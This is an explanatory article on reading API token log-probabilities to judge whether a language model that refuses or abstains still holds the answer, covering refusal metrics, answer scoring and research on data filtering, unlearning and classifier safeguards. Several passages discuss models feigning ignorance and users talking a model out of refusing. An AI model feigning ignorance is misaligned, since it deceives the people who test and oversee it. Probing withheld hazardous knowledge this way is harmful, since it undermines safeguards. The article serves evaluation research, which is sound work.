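# Reading API token log-probabilities for answers a language model declines to give

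## What do token log-probabilities show when a model declines to answer?

A large language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some companies that offer a model through a programming interface (an API) return some of these probabilities with the reply, as logarithms. The customer receives the log-probability, or logprob, of each token written and of the most likely alternatives. Providers recommend logprobs for tasks such as flagging doubtful classifications or deciding when to suggest the next word to someone typing.

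Token log-probabilities are also useful in testing. When a model refuses a question or says it does not know, the alternative tokens at that point in the reply may include the correct answer. If they do, a tester has some reason to think that the model knows the answer and is withholding it. If the answer is nowhere near the top, the model may never have learned it. The method matters most for hosted models, which testers can reach only through the API.

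### From logits to log-probabilities

The units are tokens: words, pieces of words, punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. The tokenizer that OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, uses for its gpt-oss models has 201,088. Given some text, the final layer of the network assigns every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit *z* and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

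*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and lower probabilities have negative logprobs. For example, 0.5 becomes -0.69, 0.1 becomes -2.30, 0.02 becomes -3.91 and 0.001 becomes -6.91. Raising *e* to the power of the logprob gives the probability back. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the logprobs of successive tokens add up to the logprob of the whole sequence, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains. A token with probability 0.5 followed by one with probability 0.02 makes a sequence with probability 0.01, or a logprob of about -4.6. If the logprobs of two tokens at the same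 position differ by 2, one token is *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, however small both probabilities are.

A hosted model returns log-probabilities for only the *k* likeliest tokens at each position (the top-k logprobs), not for all two hundred thousand in its vocabulary. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, used the 20 that OpenAI and DeepSeek then exposed and put the leftover probability into a single "other" entry so that the total came to 1. A token outside the list can be no likelier than the last token on it, but its probability is otherwise unknown.

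A token's log-probability describes what the model tends to write, which can differ from what is likely to be correct. When Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 to roll a six-sided die, it answered "4" in all ten trials, with an average probability above 0.9, where a fair die gives 0.167. Google's developer guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* presents logprobs as a direct measure of the model's confidence, which is too generous if confidence means the chance of being right. OpenAI's own guide distinguishes certainty in an output from the correctness of that output. The two differ even more when a model refuses, because most of the probability has gone to the words of the refusal, so a probability of 0.02 for an answer doesn't mean that the model has 2% confidence in it.

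### Each list depends on the text before it

The model computes new probabilities at every position, based on the question and the reply so far. OpenAI illustrates this by asking GPT-4o mini to complete increasingly long fragments of one sentence. After "My least favorite TV show", the three most likely tokens were "is", "My" and "was". When "is Breaking Bad" was added, "because" had a 97% probability, though it had not been among the earlier three.

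A refusal has the same effect on the lists that come after it. Suppose that a developer has told a model not to discuss geography, and a user asks for the capital of Australia in one word. The lists might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reply so far | Likeliest next tokens, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | "I" 0.90, "Sorry" 0.06, "Canberra" 0.02, "Sydney" 0.001 |
| "I" | "can't" 0.70, "'m" 0.22, "cannot" 0.05 |
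| "I can't" | "help" 0.61, "answer" 0.24, "discuss" 0.11 |
| "I can't help" | "with" 0.98, "you" 0.01 |

The correct answer, "Canberra", ranks third in the first list, with a logprob of -3.91. It is gone by the third list because "I can't Canberra" is not grammatical English, so its absence there is not evidence about whether the model knows Australia's capital. The tester also can't see what would have followed "Canberra", because, as Toney-Wails and Wails point out, providers return logprobs only along the sequence the model actually wrote.

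Experiments support the view that opening with a refusal strongly affects the rest of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested base models, which have had no safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When the researchers made its replies begin with a refusal phrase such as "I apologize", the share fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma-7B base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. They attribute this to a pattern in ordinary text, where people who start to decline usually go on declining. The researchers measured harmful replies rather than refusals, so a rambling but harmless reply would also lower the share.

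A later experiment avoids that problem because it includes harmless requests. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every harmful task in one benchmark when its replies began with "I can't". It also refused an excessive number of harmless tasks in two others, so the opening words were enough to produce a refusal whether or not the task was harmful.

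The refusing word may also come several tokens into the answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) shows ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct token by token. "Sorry" is the third token, and the refusing word ("cannot", or the first piece of "can't" or "don't") is the seventh. Across 17 completions, "sorry" was the model's top-ranked prediction at its position every time, and the refusing word was top-ranked at its position 15 times. A tester who reads the log-probability lists at those positions will mostly find apologies and their variants.

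The most useful list of log-probabilities is usually the one at the token where the reply could still turn toward either answering or declining. Whether the answer can appear in that list depends on the form of the reply. If the model would normally answer in a full sentence, the alternative to "I" at the first position is "The", not "Canberra". For this reason, Toney-Wails and Wails ended each of their prompts with an instruction to give only the result. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply. If such a model reasons in full and settles on declining, the log-probabilities at the first token of the visible reply already reflect that decision. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) inserted an empty thinking phase into two reasoning models so that the first token they measured belonged to the reply itself.

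The opening of a reply does not always decide the rest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a refusal opener as a sign of a tendency to refuse, not a guarantee. For *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), two annotators sorted reply openings into abstentions and substantive answers. They disagreed on 2.4% of the items, mostly replies that began to answer and then switched to abstaining.

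### What can lie behind a declined answer

A model can decline to answer in two broad ways. In a safety refusal, it declines because of the provider's policy or its safety training. In an abstention, it says it lacks the knowledge, with an opening such as "Beyond my knowledge" or "As of my knowledge cutoff". In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) similarly divide refusals into those where the model should not comply and those where it cannot, and then into 16 categories. They stopped trying to make the categories mutually exclusive. For example, a text-only model both cannot and should not fulfil a request for a graphic image.

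Their annotators worked from the request and the reply. The wording of a reply, though, is weak evidence of what the model holds in its weights, and for a tester at least six states are possible. ("Knows" is shorthand here for a fact stored in the weights.)

- The model knows the fact and declines by policy. Kainan and Zychlinski produced a harmless case by asking three small models for a Black Forest cake recipe, with and without a developer's instruction not to give one. With the instruction, the first-token probabilities moved towards those of ordinary safety refusals. The weights were the same both times.
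- The model knows the fact, but its training has taught it to abstain when unsure. Developers do this to reduce invented answers. The cost is that the model may also abstain on facts which it holds weakly and would have got right.
- The model feigns ignorance: it holds the fact securely and still replies that it does not know. In a taxonomy built on requests and replies, this would land among the "cannot" refusals.
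- Developers trained the model to forget the fact after it had learned it. One method, circuit breaking, adjusts the network so that text on the unwanted topic no longer produces its usual internal activity.
- The model never learned the fact. The developer may have filtered it out of the training data, but the cause can be duller. von Recum and colleagues list events after the data collection ended, and obscure facts that sit in an archive and never reached the training set.
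- A separate filter produced the refusal, and the model's own knowledge played no part in it.

A filter is often the easiest of these to recognise, because some providers label it. *Handle streaming refusals*, a page in Anthropic's Claude documentation, distinguishes refusals by classifiers, which arrive with a special stop code, from input errors and from refusals that the model writes as ordinary text. OpenAI's *Chat* reference page documents a similar code for content that the company's filters have removed, and a separate list of logprobs for refusal tokens.

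Such filters can leave a tester with no tokens to read, or with tokens from a different model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a block can come before any output, in which case there are no tokens, or in the middle of a reply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small classifiers that detect certain biology requests to Fable 5 and pass them to Opus 5, a less capable model. The response then reflects what Opus 5 knows, and a tester who overlooked the switch would wrongly attribute it to Fable 5.

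### Why outsiders want to tell the states apart

The main case is a developer's claim that it removed hazardous material from the training data. OpenAI states that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for its gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the company also trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests. If such a model refuses a hazardous question, the refusal reveals nothing about the filtering, because it would look the same whether the filters had caught everything or nothing.

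*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) measured one practical consequence of this difference. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. According to the paper, earlier suppression methods had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps. This suggests that training a model to forget often leaves much of the knowledge in place. A similar worry with a hosted model is that a user could talk it out of refusing,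 since if the model still has the knowledge, its refusal was the main obstacle to getting an answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A test of what a model has learned therefore has to leave the answer out of the prompt.

"Removed" can also mean several things. In one experiment, Anthropic scored each document with a classifier and discarded those above a threshold, which leaves in any document the classifier scores too low. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their weight in the training mix rather than removing them, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*. A developer can describe its filtering truthfully and still have a model that learned the fact from the remaining data,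 so an outsider has to test the model to find out whether it did.

Log-probabilities may help show whether a model that declines to answer knows the answer. The hypothesis is that the model is withholding knowledge if the correct answer ranks high among the alternatives to the refusal. In the invented example, a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" 20 times the probability of "Sydney", although it is about to write neither. A model that had never learned the capital would have no particular reason to prefer Canberra, and might well prefer Sydney because it is more famous. The ranking is evidence of knowledge to the extent that a model that knows the answer is more likely to produce that ranking than one that is guessing.

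The answer's rank in the API's list of top tokens is easier to predict for some reasons for declining than for others. If the model declines by policy, or abstains because it only partly knows the fact, the answer should appear below the refusal, unless the refusal takes so much of the probability that the answer drops off the list. If the model never learned the fact, the answer should rank no higher than a guess. Training to forget could produce either pattern, depending on how thoroughly the model forgot. The rank is harder to predict when the model feigns ignorance, because the training that taught it to hide the fact may also have lowered the answer's rank.

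## How can refusal be measured from the first tokens, and does the measure tell policy from ignorance?

Before looking for a withheld answer, a tester needs to know how likely the model is to decline. A single reply shows only whether the model declined that time. The log-probabilities at the start of the reply can be used to estimate the refusal probability, which is the total probability of all replies that begin by declining. Nobody can list every such reply, so researchers work from a short list of typical openings. The three main ways of doing this can give quite different numbers for the same question.

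### Adding up first tokens

The simplest estimate comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They noticed that each chat model begins its refusals with a small number of characteristic phrases. For each model family they chose a set *R* of tokens that start those phrases, and added up the probabilities of these tokens at the first position of the reply:

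*P*(refusal) = Σ *p*(*t*), over all tokens *t* in *R*

For Llama-2, Llama-3, Gemma and Yi, the set *R* contains only "I", from phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". For Qwen, it also contains "As", from "As an AI".

The researchers then converted the sum into log-odds, which they call the refusal metric:

refusal metric = ln( *P*(refusal) / (1 − *P*(refusal)) )

The metric is 0 when the refusal probability is 0.5, 2.2 when it is 0.9, and 6.9 when it is 0.999. It therefore separates probabilities near 1 that would otherwise look alike, and it does the same near 0.

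Arditi and colleagues designed the metric to save computation, since it needs only one forward pass instead of a whole reply. They used it to filter their data, dropping harmful instructions that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0. They consider it more accurate to generate the full reply and judge the text.

A tester can compute the same sum for a hosted model from its top-k logprobs. Refusal tokens missing from the list usually add little to the sum. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0001, two missing refusal tokens would add at most 0.0002.

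The choice of tokens matters more. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, made a separate list of refusal tokens for each language. They gave the model harmful and harmless prompts in that language and kept the first tokens that were both frequent and distinctive in the replies to the harmful ones. A list made this way covers safety refusals, but to cover abstentions, a tester would need to start from questions the model cannot answer.

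### Scoring whole openings

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use complete openings instead of single tokens. They multiply the token probabilities within each opening *y* and then add up the results over a list *S* of openings:

*P*(refusal) = Σ *P*(*y*), over all openings *y* in *S*

This sum is a probability only if no opening on the list is the start of another. In the invented example of the capital of Australia, "Sorry" had a probability of 0.06, "I can't" had 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, and "I cannot" had 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, for a total of 0.735. Adding "I can't help", which has a probability of 0.63 × 0.61, or about 0.38, would raise the total to 1.12, which is impossible for a probability. Every reply that begins "I can't help" also begins "I can't", so the sum counts those replies twice. Keeping only the shorter opening fixes this.

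The list that Lu and colleagues used appears to break this rule, since it includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with". Some double counting does little harm to their main purpose, which was to track how the sum changes as a model trains. It would matter more to a tester who wanted to read the sum as a probability.

Longer openings also score lower simply because they contain more tokens. This was a problem for Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, who compared refusals in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Tokenizers split Amharic, for instance, into more pieces than English. The researchers therefore computed a second measure alongside the summed probability. They divided each opening's log-probability by its number of tokens, |*y*|, and kept the best result:

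score = max over *y* of ln *P*(*y*) / |*y*|

In the Australian example the best opening is "I can't", with a score of -0.46 / 2 = -0.23.

Dividing by length also introduces a bias, because the later tokens of a stock phrase are almost certain once the phrase has begun, and they pull the average up. For example, if the first token of a ten-token opening has a probability of 0.01 and the other nine have 0.99 each, the model would begin a reply this way less than 1% of the time. Yet the score is -0.47, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.63 per token.

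The results from Oppong and colleagues show that the two measures can rank languages very differently. For literal translations of harmful prompts, Amharic had the best length-normalised score of the four languages (-1.28) but the lowest summed refusal probability (0.18%). Hausa had a worse score (-1.56) but a higher refusal probability (3.57%). The researchers prefer the normalised score for comparing languages. For a single question to a single model, the summed probability is easier to interpret because it estimates how often the model would decline.

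Both measures miss refusals with unexpected wording. When Oppong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 a prompt in Twi, it apologised in French and said the question seemed to be in Wolof. A list of English and Twi openings would not have caught that. The researchers add that low scores may partly reflect garbled output in these languages, and treat the score as supplementary evidence.

| Measure | Value in the Australian example | Main weakness |
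|---|---|---|
| First-token sum ("I", "Sorry") | 0.96 | Counts ordinary answers that start with "I" |
| Sum over whole openings ("Sorry", "I can't", "I cannot") | 0.735 | Misses unlisted openings; double-counts overlapping ones |
| Length-normalised best opening ("I can't") | -0.23 | Is not a probability; favours long stock phrases |

Scoring whole openings usually requires prompt scoring, because the tester needs log-probabilities for text that the model did not write. The first-token sum requires only the ordinary top-k list, and with many hosted models it is the only one of the three measures that a tester can compute directly.

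### The ambiguity of "I"

The first token alone may not show whether a reply is a refusal. "I" can begin "I can't help with that", "I think it's Canberra" or "I'd be happy to help". In the Australian example, most of the gap between 0.96 and 0.735 comes from replies that begin "I'm", which could continue with "sorry" or "happy to help".

How often "I" is a misleading sign of refusal depends on the questions. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct starts most of its refusals with "I". Its replies to harmless requests start in more varied ways, and their most likely first token, "Here", has an average probability of only 0.26.

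*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checks the token more directly, on open-ended questions about biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers collected ten replies per question from Llama-3.1-8B and sorted them into refusals and other replies. The large majority of refusals began with "I". Almost none of the other replies did, and they most often began with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). So "I" is a good sign of refusal on technical questions. It would probably be a worse one on requests for advice or opinions, where an answer can naturally start with "I".

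A longer opening is less ambiguous but misses refusals with other wordings. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested "I can't" on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They generated replies to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and used a language model and human reviewers to label each reply. Llama refused 3,516. For each prompt they also computed the log-probability of "I can't", adding together the versions with two different apostrophes, which the tokenizer treats as different tokens.

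"I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals, but it predicted refusal less well, with an AUROC of 0.764 on a balanced sample. This means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The missing 12% of refusals cannot explain the whole shortfall in AUROC. If the other 88% had all scored above every answered prompt, and the missing 12% had done no better than chance, the AUROC would have been 0.88 + 0.06 = 0.94. So the score must also have ranked many answered prompts above prompts the model refused with "I can't".

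In the same work, Habibi and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts this log-probability from the model's internal features. On one set of harmful prompts, the cut-off that best separated refusals from answers was about -28, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a trillion. This is puzzling, because a model that regularly opens its refusals with "I can't" must give those words a substantial probability. Habibi and colleagues take the result to mean that "I can't" has a low log-probability even when the model refuses, but the cut-off applied to the regression's predictions, which may be far from the true values. A mismatch between the text they scored and the text the model writes, such as an extra space, could also produce such a low cut-off. A tester can check for a mismatch by taking a refusal that the model actually wrote and comparing its returned log-probabilities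 with the scores for the same words.

### Classifying the whole list

A tester can also train a classifier on the log-probabilities of the first token instead of choosing refusal tokens by hand. Kainan and Zychlinski, who ran the cake-recipe test, did this with a dataset of about 3,000 chats in four classes: Refusal, Thanks, Hello and Chat. The Refusal chats end in a harmful request from AdvBench, a public collection. The Chat class began with about 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca, another public collection.

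For each chat, the researchers recorded the first-token log-probabilities as a vector, with one number per token. A nearest-neighbour classifier then predicts the class of a new chat from the classes of the three chats with the most similar vectors. The researchers divided the data into five parts and tested on each part in turn, training on the other four. Each model needs its own set of examples because the vectors of different models are not comparable.

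GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash returned only their 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers built shorter vectors from those. For the Refusal class, the F1 score was 0.987 for GPT-4o and 0.995 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. (F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that are correct with the share of actual refusals that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect.) The five smaller models with full vectors scored between 0.997 and 0.999, so limiting the list to 20 tokens lowered the score very little. The lowest score was 0.826, for greetings to Gemini, a class that made up only about 1.4% of the data.

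These scores probably overstate how well the method detects refusals. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled each chat by the type of prompt, not by what the model replied. If GPT-4o answered a harmful request, the chat still counted as a refusal. The F1 scores therefore measure how well the first-token list identifies harmful requests, which reflects refusal detection only as far as the models refused those requests.

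The dataset may also have made the task easier, because the researchers used the same harmful messages twice, once alone and once at the end of a longer chat. If one copy was in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier had already seen something very similar. The researchers mention balancing the classes in the five-way split, but not keeping such copies together.

The most relevant finding for a tester is that the small models evidently began their replies in similar ways when they could not help and when they would not. Some Alpaca instructions come with a separate piece of text, which the researchers had left out, so the models received requests such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. These harmless requests ended up much closer to the Refusal class than other chats did, because the models replied that they could not help. The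 requests were labelled Chat, so each one that the classifier mistook for a refusal counted as an error. The classifier made few errors in total, so either it could still tell these requests from refusals or there were not many of them.

### Do safety refusals and abstentions look different?

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the closest comparison of the two. Earlier studies had used unrelated prompts for each kind of refusal, so any difference might have come from the topics. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts. In one template, the user asks how to find someone's phone number. The abstention version names a person or thing that does not exist, and the safety version names a real but sensitive target. Two control prompts keep almost the same wording but ask for something the model can properly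 answer.

The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and versions they had trained further to give both kinds of refusal. They examined each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. For each kind of refusal, they measured how this state differed between the control prompts and the declined prompts.

The two changes were similar. At the layer where they agreed most, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across the six models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the internal states also recognised abstentions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on abstentions recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

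Clear signs of the reason for declining appeared mainly in the last layers. For one of the models, Son and colleagues translated these late signals into words. The component shared by both kinds of refusal raised words such as "sorry" and "regret" and lowered "yes" and "sure". The component that differed favoured "Based" and "presently" for abstentions, and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. The researchers call this pattern "commit-then-specify" because the model first commits to declining and then specifies why. The order refers to layers of the network, so both stages happen before the model writes its first token.

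If this account is right, a refusal probability based on "I" and "Sorry" mostly measures the shared commitment, so it would be high for both kinds of refusal. This fits what Kainan and Zychlinski saw with the missing-context requests. The late signals suggest that words typical of one kind might appear further down the top-k list, but Son and colleagues did not test that. Their method needs access to the model's internals, and they leave output-level measures for closed models to future work.

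The study also covers only clear cases. The researchers kept a set of prompts only if all six models declined and answered as intended. Their abstention prompts mostly asked about things that do not exist or that the model has no way to support, so there was no stored answer to withhold. A model that knows a fact and abstains anyway might differ internally.

"As" can begin either a policy refusal or an admission of ignorance, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the first token alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* identifies an internal direction associated with abstention in Qwen3-1.7B, and the ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "as", which suggests that "As" marks ignorance. However, Arditi and colleagues include "As" in their list of refusal tokens for Qwen because its safety refusals often begin "As an AI", and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses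 Refusal* does the same for Qwen3-8B because of "As a language model". "As of my knowledge cutoff" and "As an AI" differ only from the second token onward, and a hosted model returns log-probabilities for the token after "As" only if it actually wrote "As".

Using one matched pair of prompts, Son and colleagues also showed that changing a model's internal state can change its stated reason, even when the prompt and weights stay the same. Adding the abstention component made the reply mention uncertainty more, while adding the safety component made it mention harm more.

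A developer could train a model to mark whether a refusal comes from policy or ignorance. Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained models to begin every reply with a special marker for either refusing or responding. One version had five refusal markers, each for a different category of reason. The probability of each marker at the first position then gives a refusal probability by category, without a list of phrases. The reply usually matches the marker but is not guaranteed to. An outside tester could use this method only if the provider trained the model this way and included the markers in the log-probabilities it returns.

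### Does the refusal probability follow ignorance?

Even if the first tokens do not reveal why a model declines, its refusal probability might still rise on questions that it can't answer. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a measure of this called the Refusal Index. For each question *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the probability that the model refuses and *w*ᵢ the probability that it answers wrongly. The Refusal Index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two across a set of questions:

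Refusal Index = Corr( Rank(*r*ᵢ), Rank(*w*ᵢ) )

The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It is 0 if refusals have no relation to difficulty. Because the index uses ranks, a model that refuses often and one that rarely refuses can have the same index.

Pan and colleagues used only the text of the replies, not logprobs. They first asked factual questions and let the model decline, then repeated the questions it had declined and asked for an answer to every one. This gave them four counts, the right and wrong answers among the questions the model had declined and among those it had not. They then used a statistical model to estimate the correlation between refusal and error that best fits those counts, assuming that each refusal or error occurs when an unseen, normally distributed quantity passes a threshold.

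Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions. It gets 15 of the other 60 wrong, and when asked the 40 again, it gets 30 wrong. If refusals were unrelated to errors, about 18 of the 40 would be wrong. The estimated Refusal Index is about 0.69. The model is quite good at declining questions it would get wrong, but it also declined ten that it could answer.

The researchers applied the method to 16 models and five datasets, including hosted models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They found that highly accurate models could still be unreliable at choosing which questions to decline. Model family predicted the index better than model size did. Refusals also became less reliable when the prompt contained distracting text without the answer.

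Pan and colleagues also claim that the index stays stable when instructions make a model more or less cautious. For five models on one dataset, its average relative change was 0.07, compared with 0.54 in magnitude for the F-score, an older measure that combines accuracy with the number of questions attempted. The 0.07 average is low partly because increases and decreases cancelled out. Individual changes ranged from -0.19 to +0.42, with an average size of about 0.18. The index is therefore less steady than the 0.07 average implies, though still steadier than the F-score.

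As a preliminary check suggested by the index, a tester with log-probabilities can compute the refusal probability for many harmless questions with known answers and see whether it rises with the error rate. If it does, a high refusal probability on a new question of the same kind is some evidence of ignorance. If it doesn't, the refusal probability is little evidence of what the model knows. Either result describes an average over many questions, so it can't show whether the model knows one particular fact. It also may not apply to safety refusals, which a question's topic can trigger regardless of what the model knows.

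The check cannot detect feigned ignorance. Pan and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer, so they score a model that still declines in the second run as if it could not answer. If a model refused the same set of answerable questions in both runs, its refusals would match its apparent errors perfectly, and it would receive a high Refusal Index.

Training can also change the refusal probability without changing the model's knowledge much. Lu and colleagues tracked this probability while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and refusals of harmful requests. Early in training, the refusal probability for "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms" rose to about 10%. The model's general ability held up, and there is no sign that it lost its knowledge of hurricanes.

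The refusal probability determines how much probability is left for everything else. In the Australian example, the tokens "I" and "Sorry" have a combined probability of 0.96 at the first position. That leaves at most 0.04 for one-word answers, of which "Canberra" has 0.02. Any evidence that the model knows the answer lies in how it divides the remainder among the possible answers, which the refusal probability doesn't show.

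## How is the likelihood of a particular answer scored?

To see how a model divides the remaining probability among the possible answers, a tester scores the correct answer alongside some wrong ones. Researchers use five scores for this:

| Score | Formula | Needs prompt scoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probability | *p*("C") | No |
| Option share | *p*("C") / (*p*("A") + *p*("B") + *p*("C") + *p*("D")) | No |
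| Answer likelihood | *p*(*a*₁) × *p*(*a*₂ after *a*₁) × … | Yes |
| Length-normalised likelihood | (answer likelihood)^(1/*n*) | Yes |
| Probability of "True" | *p*("True"), after asking whether a given answer is correct | No |

Here *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the answer's tokens, and *n* is their number. Scores that don't need prompt scoring still require the relevant tokens to appear in the top-k list.

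### The option letter and the option share

Lettered options reduce each answer to a single token. Suppose a tester asks for the capital of Washington state and offers A) Seattle, B) Spokane, C) Olympia and D) Tacoma. The model is about to decline, and its first position looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| Token | Probability | Logprob | Option share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.90 | -0.11 | |
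| "Sorry" | 0.05 | -3.00 | |
| "C" | 0.020 | -3.91 | 0.69 |
| "Unfortunately" | 0.010 | -4.61 | |
| "A" | 0.004 | -5.52 | 0.14 |
| "B" | 0.003 | -5.81 | 0.10 |
| "D" | 0.002 | -6.21 | 0.07 |

"C" ranks third, with 2% of the probability, so if the tester sent the question many times, about one reply in fifty would start with "C". As with "Canberra" earlier, the 2% is not the model's confidence in the answer. The rank depends on how many different words the model might use to start a refusal. If it began every apology with "I", "C" would rank second.

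The option share leaves out the refusal. The four letters have a combined probability of 0.029, so the share for "C" is 0.020 / 0.029 = 0.69. Among replies that start with an option letter, 69% would start with "C". If the model became more inclined to refuse and the probabilities of all four letters fell in proportion, the share for "C" would stay at 0.69. This makes the share more useful than the raw probability for comparing questions that the model refuses to different degrees.

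The share would be 0.69 whether the letters' total probability was 0.029 or 0.000029, so a tester should also report that total (the coverage). Chat models can give unlikely first tokens very little probability. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on a set of school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth about 0.0000003. Some of the letters could easily be missing from a top-20 list, and the tester could then only put bounds on the share.

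A share of 0.69 does not mean that Olympia has a 69% chance of being correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) compared probabilities with accuracy in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on questions with lettered options: options given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Models with further training on human feedback were poorly calibrated until the researchers divided the logits by 2.5, which made the probabilities less extreme. The same adjustment would lower Olympia's share from 0.69 to 0.42. Olympia would still rank first, so the order of the options is safer to interpret than the exact share.

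### Scoring the words of the answer

Without lettered options, the tester has to score the answer's own words. The answer likelihood multiplies the probability of each token, given the question *q* and the tokens before it:

*P*(*a*) = Π *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁), over all *n* tokens of the answer

Suppose the tokenizer splits "Olympia" into "Olymp" and "ia". If "Olymp" has a probability of 0.008 at the first position and "ia" is almost certain to follow, the likelihood of "Olympia" is about 0.008. If a hosted model starts its reply with "I", the API may list "Olymp" among the candidates for the first token, but not the "ia" that would follow it, so the tester needs prompt scoring to get the probability of "ia".

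Answers can overlap, as refusal openings do. For example, the likelihood of "Washington" includes replies that continue with "D.C." *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, multiplies each candidate's likelihood by the probability that the reply stops there, so that "1" can't be credited with the probability of "14". The candidates are then mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to the chance that the model gives any valid answer. For numbers up to 30, this chance ranged from 0.211 to almost 1 across the combinations of instruction-tuned model and prompt kept for the main analysis. It was below 0.0001 for one combination that fell short of the cut-off.

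Long answers score lower than short ones, just as long refusal openings do. Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the *n*th root, which is the same as averaging the logprobs:

*P*ₙₒᵣₘ(*a*) = *P*(*a*)^(1/*n*) = exp( (1/*n*) Σ ln *p*(*a*ᵢ | *q*, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁) )

The bias towards stock phrases applies here too, and refusals add a further problem. Suppose a model, when it does answer, outputs "Seattle" (one token) 60% of the time and "Olympia" (two tokens) 20% of the time. The normalised scores are 0.60 for Seattle and √0.20 ≈ 0.45 for Olympia, so Seattle scores higher.

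Now suppose that 96% of the probability goes to refusals and the answers shrink in proportion. Seattle's likelihood becomes 0.024 and Olympia's becomes 0.008, so Seattle is still three times as likely. But the normalised scores become 0.024 and √0.008 = 0.089, which puts Olympia first. This happens because the one-token score is multiplied by 0.04 and the two-token score by only √0.04 = 0.2. A tester using the normalised score might conclude that the model was withholding the correct answer, when it actually gives the wrong one a higher probability. For declined questions, it is safer to use the plain likelihood or to compare only candidates with the same number of tokens.

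### Asking whether an answer is true

A tester can also give the model an answer and ask whether it is correct. In the format that Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, then offers the labels "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score, P(True), is the probability of the "True" label. Since the proposed answer is already in the prompt, the tester can read the score from the first output position and doesn't need prompt scoring.

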